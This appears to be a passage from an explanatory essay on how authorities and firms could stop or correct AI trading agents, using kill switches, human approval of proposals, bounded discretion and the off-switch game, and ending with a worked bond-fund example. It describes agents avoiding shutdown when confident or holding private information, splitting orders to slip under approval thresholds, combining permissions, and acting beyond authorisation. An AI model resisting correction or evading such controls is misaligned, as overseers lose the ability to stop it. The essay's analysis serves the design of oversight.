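An authority first has to notice a problem, work out how many firms it affects and find a legal power that covers it. According to Commons, the Bank of England usually talks to firms before regulators. This gives firms a chance to correct an official's mistake, but a fast sell-off may not leave enough time for it. An exchange's automatic halt avoids the delay because officials agreed on the conditions beforehand.

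Bank Underground's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025) suggests using payment networks instead. If agents depend on systems such as Visa, SWIFT or Stripe, withdrawing their access would work as a kill switch, because an agent needs to move money to do much on a large scale. The post proposes a two-tier financial system that would restrict agents while leaving people in control of their own money. This method could stop an agent whose owner is unknown or refuses to cooperate. It would work badly for the bond fund, because the agent couldn't pay investors who are leaving, which may alarm the rest.

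The danger could extend beyond one fund. The Bank of England's AI Consortium is a group of experts from finance, technology and universities who advise on AI in UK finance. In February, some members questioned whether using a kill switch to shut down a system might also impede payments across the financial system, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026).

Ending a halt can be as difficult as starting one. When the London Metal Exchange reopened nickel trading on 16 March 2022, eight days after suspending it, a software error let through trades outside the new 5% price limit, and the exchange had to stop trading again. If all hundred bond funds still want to sell when a halt ends, the halt has only postponed the fall in prices. An authority could use the halt to publish the total amount that funds want to sell, so that buyers have time to raise cash and make offers.

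### Proposals and discretion

An agent can propose a change to its objective without being able to make the change itself. The proposal would state the new setting, the reason for it, the expected effects and an end date. A person would approve or reject it, and software outside the model would apply any approved change. This uses the agent's speed in spotting problems while leaving the choice of aims to people.

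People who review an agent's proposals may approve whatever they see. Someone who receives 100 proposals an hour has 36 seconds for each, and will probably spend less than that on the last one after 99 good ones. The agent also controls the evidence. If it reports only that selling would cut the worst loss from 15 to 4, the reviewer won't learn that selling costs more on average. A separate program should calculate each proposal's effects and show the alternatives that the agent rejected.

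Limited discretion removes the wait by letting the agent change a setting or take an action within fixed bounds. Those bounds have to suit the way the agent makes decisions. With a penalty on expected shortfall, the bond-fund agent switches from holding everything to selling everything when the penalty's weight, k, passes about 0.09. Letting the agent move k even between 0.08 and 0.10 therefore gives it complete control over whether the fund holds or sells all its bonds. Permission to sell up to 10% of the bonds costs the owners at most 0.4 at current prices. The 10% limit must apply to total sales, because an agent allowed to sell 10% of its remaining bonds every hour could sell more than half of them in seven hours.

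Two agents with limited permissions can do together what neither may do alone. For example, if one may move cash between a client's accounts and another may make payments from the current account, together they could empty the client's savings. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), by researchers at Santander's AI laboratory, discusses such combinations and proposes a design that no bank is known to use. The system would give agents more authority while they comply and reduce it after a violation. It would also keep each amendment to the rules as a dated, auditable version.

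The researchers expect such containment to work only if every important action passes through a checkpoint and the monitor reacts before serious harm occurs. They also want firms to measure its drawbacks, including false alarms, delays and lost business. Giving agents more authority when they comply has a further weakness, because a year of good conduct in calm markets is weak evidence of how an agent will handle its first sell-off.

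### Promises that people expect to be broken

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the classic argument for fixed rules in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. The government announces that it won't build dams there, but everyone can foresee that dams will become worthwhile once people have built houses. People therefore build, and the government pays for the dams. Each government decision is sensible at the time, yet the result is worse than if the government had been unable to change its mind.

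The same can happen with a promise to leave fund managers alone. In the earlier example of moral hazard, keeping a tenth of a fund in cash cost 0.1% of its assets a year. The cash saved 0.12% a year if every fund sold in a crisis, but only 0.03% if the authority ordered them all to hold. Suppose the authority promises never to give that order, and funds believe there is a chance q that it will break the promise. The cash then saves

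0.12 − 0.09q

per cent a year on average, which is less than its cost once q exceeds about 22%. Funds that doubt the promise stop keeping cash, so the next crisis is worse and the order becomes harder to resist.

Clients also respond to promises they doubt. If the bond fund's owners suspect that the firm will put the market first in a crisis despite the mandate, the most cautious will withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

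A firm can program an agent to carry out a rule that the firm would later prefer to break. But if the firm's managers can edit the program during a crisis, the commitment is no stronger than a promise from them.

A rule that nobody can change may fit badly in a crisis that its designers didn't foresee. If following it would be ruinous, people will expect someone to find a way around it. Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) proposes a compromise for central banks in which politicians can overrule an independent banker but face a penalty for doing so, which leads them to intervene only in extreme conditions. A bond-fund firm could copy this by agreeing to publish its reasons and give up a year's fee, worth 1, whenever it departs from the mandate. The firm would then have little reason to depart from it for a small benefit, and owners could expect the mandate to hold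 in ordinary sell-offs.

### Why an agent would accept correction

An override also depends on the agent letting people use it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues study when a machine would have a reason to do so in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). A robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. It wants what the person wants but isn't sure what that is. The person knows, and stops the action if it would do them harm. If u is the value of the action to the person, and switching off is worth zero, then:

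value of acting = average of u

value of waiting = average of max(u, 0)

Waiting is never worse, because the person removes the cases in which u is negative.

Suppose the bond-fund agent assigns a 40% probability that a loss above 10 would wreck the owners' plans. If it would, selling is worth 5 more to them than holding. Otherwise, selling is worth 1 less, which is the difference in average loss. A manager who knows the owners' situation can approve or stop the sale.

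| Choice | Calculation | Average value compared with holding |
|---|---|---|
| Sell immediately | 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 | 1.4 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 |
| Ask the manager | 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 0 | 2.0 |

Asking gains 0.6 over selling immediately, because the manager stops the sales that the owners wouldn't want.

That advantage can disappear if the manager makes mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking her is worth 2 − 2.6e, and the agent does better by selling without asking once e exceeds 23%. The advantage also disappears after seven and a half minutes of waiting if each minute makes the sale cost 0.2 more.

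The agent is less willing to wait when it is more confident about what the owners need. If it puts the chance that they need safety at 99% instead of 40%, asking gains only 0.01, and an error rate of 0.2% is enough to make it act alone. In this game, an agent that is wrongly certain of its objective has the least reason to accept correction, even though it needs correction most.

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything that matters. A trading agent often has information that its manager lacks. Garber, Subramani and colleagues show in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) that an agent with private information may do best by avoiding shutdown, even if it shares the person's goals and the person is perfectly rational.

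When an authority controls the switch, it and the agent may also not share a goal. Suppose a regulator would stop every sale during a crisis to protect the market. For an agent that cares only about the fund's owners, asking the regulator is worth zero, compared with 1.4 for selling. The agent in this game has no reason to submit to the halt, so the exchange or the firm's order software has to enforce it without relying on the agent to cooperate. They also have to enforce it on any language model not built to be uncertain about its owner's wishes, because the theorem doesn't apply to it.

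Kydland and Prescott's argument favours making objectives hard to change, because people will be tempted to abandon a good rule. The off-switch game favours keeping objectives open to correction in case an agent is following a bad one. A firm can guard against both mistakes by making it easy to stop an agent and hard to rewrite its objective.

### Rules and proposals in late 2026

Existing law mostly concerns stopping a system rather than changing its objective. EU rules on algorithmic trading require investment firms to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on any trading venue. The UK has kept this requirement. The function doesn't undo completed trades, close positions or give the algorithm a new goal. For the bond fund, using it would leave the sale half finished, an outcome nobody chose.

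In the US, the SEC's Market Access Rule requires brokers to control the systems that check orders before they reach an exchange, and to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission proposed compulsory kill switches in 2015. It withdrew the proposal in 2020 and adopted broader principles for exchanges instead.

The EU AI Act requires more for systems it classes as high-risk. The people overseeing such a system must be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring for individuals and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not trading, so the bond-fund agent is probably outside it. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for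 the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

In June, the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) proposed 12 non-binding practices for financial firms. A law firm still expects them to influence supervisors, according to its note on Mondaq, *The FSB's Sound Practices For Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). The draft asked firms to limit what agents may do and to require human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above a certain size, The Standard reported in *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). The draft also suggested that firms could treat agents as "synthetic employees".

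The FSB published its final text on 15 October, after a year of incidents in which AI agents acted beyond what their operators had authorised. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB wants closer oversight of higher-risk uses and clear, risk-based criteria for when an agent must ask for approval. The FSB dropped the comparison between agents and employees because agents don't reason like people and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. According to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), the amount of oversight should also depend on how autonomous, complex and explainable a system is.

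A firm still has to write triggers that an agent can't avoid. If the bond-fund agent needs approval for any sale above 1, it could sell 10 without approval in twenty orders of 0.5. It might do so just because small orders get better prices, with no intent to evade the rule. The threshold should therefore apply to the day's total sales.

The Bank of England's work on halting agents is still research. In its Project Logos simulations, which Breeden described in June, AI agents act as portfolio managers in an artificial market. The simulations could also explore whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches. In April, Breeden (2026) told MPs in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that the Bank was keeping under review whether its rules, which don't single out any technology, need further guardrails.

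By November the Financial Policy Committee wanted safeguards to increase with the authority firms give their agents. According to Business Quarter, 46% of the firms that fully answered the Bank and FCA's October survey had agents that could act within defined restrictions, and 22% had systems with conditional autonomy. Only 2%, or about two firms, reported broad autonomy. Most firms can therefore still decide who may change an agent's objective before the agent has much power to act on it.

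### A person in the loop

Keeping a human in the loop usually means a person approves an agent's action before it takes effect. Breeden told the same June audience that relying on this for every action is "unlikely to be realistic". The arithmetic supports her. If an agent places 1,000 orders a day and a person spends 30 seconds on each, checking them takes more than eight hours, and in a sell-off the agent might place that many in a minute.

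The call for more human oversight in the FSB's October text is compatible with Breeden's doubts about how much people could provide. The FSB wants people to approve actions that cross a risk threshold, and Breeden objected to relying on them for all actions. They could still disagree about a fast crisis, in which thousands of orders may cross the threshold at once.

In February, members of the AI Consortium said agents might shorten decision times so much that firms would struggle to escalate problems to senior staff or use kill switches and circuit breakers. One member thought firms might need to monitor the parts of a system in real time, because errors could become hard to detect from its outputs. But some members asked whether AI-driven markets pose any new risks compared with algorithmic trading, which regulators already know.

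By June the group had moved towards preparing responses in advance. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for that month's meeting describe four steps for handling a failure. A firm identifies the type of failure, detects it from observable signals, gathers the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it and applies a control chosen beforehand. Members also suggested war games, in which staff practise against simulated failures. These steps let people make decisions in advance, when they have time to think, but they work only for failures that somebody has anticipated. The members' views don't commit the Bank or the FCA.

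Jonathan Hall took a firmer position in his 2024 speech. Global Trading quotes him as saying that trading algorithms must have internal stop limits and "external human oversight, including a kill switch". This doesn't require a person to approve each order, and the internal limits would take effect if the person reacted too slowly.

*Agents of Change, Indeed*, a blog post replying to Breeden, argues that basic security is a more urgent problem than the emergency brake, because the Bank's cyber tests show that financial firms still struggle with it. Anyone who steals a manager's password can use the manager's kill switch, and if the password also allows changes to the mandate, the thief can rewrite the fund's objective. Requiring two approvals from separate accounts would make a stolen password less useful, which is another reason to accept the delay.

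### One revision of the bond fund's mandate

Suppose the bond fund tells its owners in advance how its objective can change. In normal markets, the agent seeks the highest average return. In a crisis, it must limit the worst possible loss to 10 and sell only as much as that requires. The crisis objective takes effect when a stress index reaches 5 or when owners withdraw more than 5% of the fund in a day, so a run can trigger it even while prices are steady. The agent may sell up to 10% of the bonds on its own, but it needs approval from the portfolio manager and the risk officer to sell more. A regulator also limits every fund to selling 30% of its bonds a day.

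At 10:00 on a Monday the index reaches 5. Software outside the model cancels the agent's open orders and stops it from buying. The agent sells 10% of the bonds, which costs the owners 0.4 and reduces their worst loss from 15 to 13.9. At 10:02 it proposes further sales, and a separate program calculates the results.

| Total share of bonds sold | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (already sold) | 3.1 | 13.9 |
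| 45% (proposed) | 3.5 | 10 |
| 100% | 4 | 4 |

The risk officer checks the forecast against a different source, which puts the chance of the bad case at 25% instead of 20%. This raises the average loss from holding but leaves the worst losses in the table unchanged. Since the crisis objective depends on the worst loss, she approves the proposal, and the portfolio manager does too. By 10:20 the agent has permission to continue. If either had refused or failed to answer by 10:30, the agent would have kept the remaining bonds. That default exposes the owners to a loss of 13.9, so the fund has to disclose the default along with the rest of the procedure.

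The agent sells another 20% on Monday and then reaches the regulator's limit. If the bonds collapse overnight, the owners will lose 11.7 instead of 10. It would be unfair to blame the firm for the extra 1.7, because the regulator imposed the limit to protect other people. On Tuesday morning the agent sells the last 15% and stops.

Under the mandate, the crisis objective ends once the index has stayed below 3 and withdrawals have been normal for two days in a row. It also expires after five trading days unless both approvers renew it, so it can't stay in place through neglect. The index drops below 3 on Wednesday, and by Thursday evening both conditions have held for two days. The two approvers confirm that the data are genuine, and the agent returns to its normal objective on Friday.

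Prices have recovered fully by then, but the fund's value has not. It holds 54.5 in bonds and 43.6 in cash, about 98.2 in total. If a hundred funds spent all their cash on bonds immediately, they would push prices up just as their sales had pushed them down. The mandate therefore limits the agent to buying 10 a day, and the fund is fully invested again after five trading days.

The firm then sends the owners a record of the trigger, the proposal, the two approvals and every trade. The protection cost them 1.8 in a week when prices recovered. If prices had collapsed after Tuesday morning, the owners would have lost 10 rather than 15.
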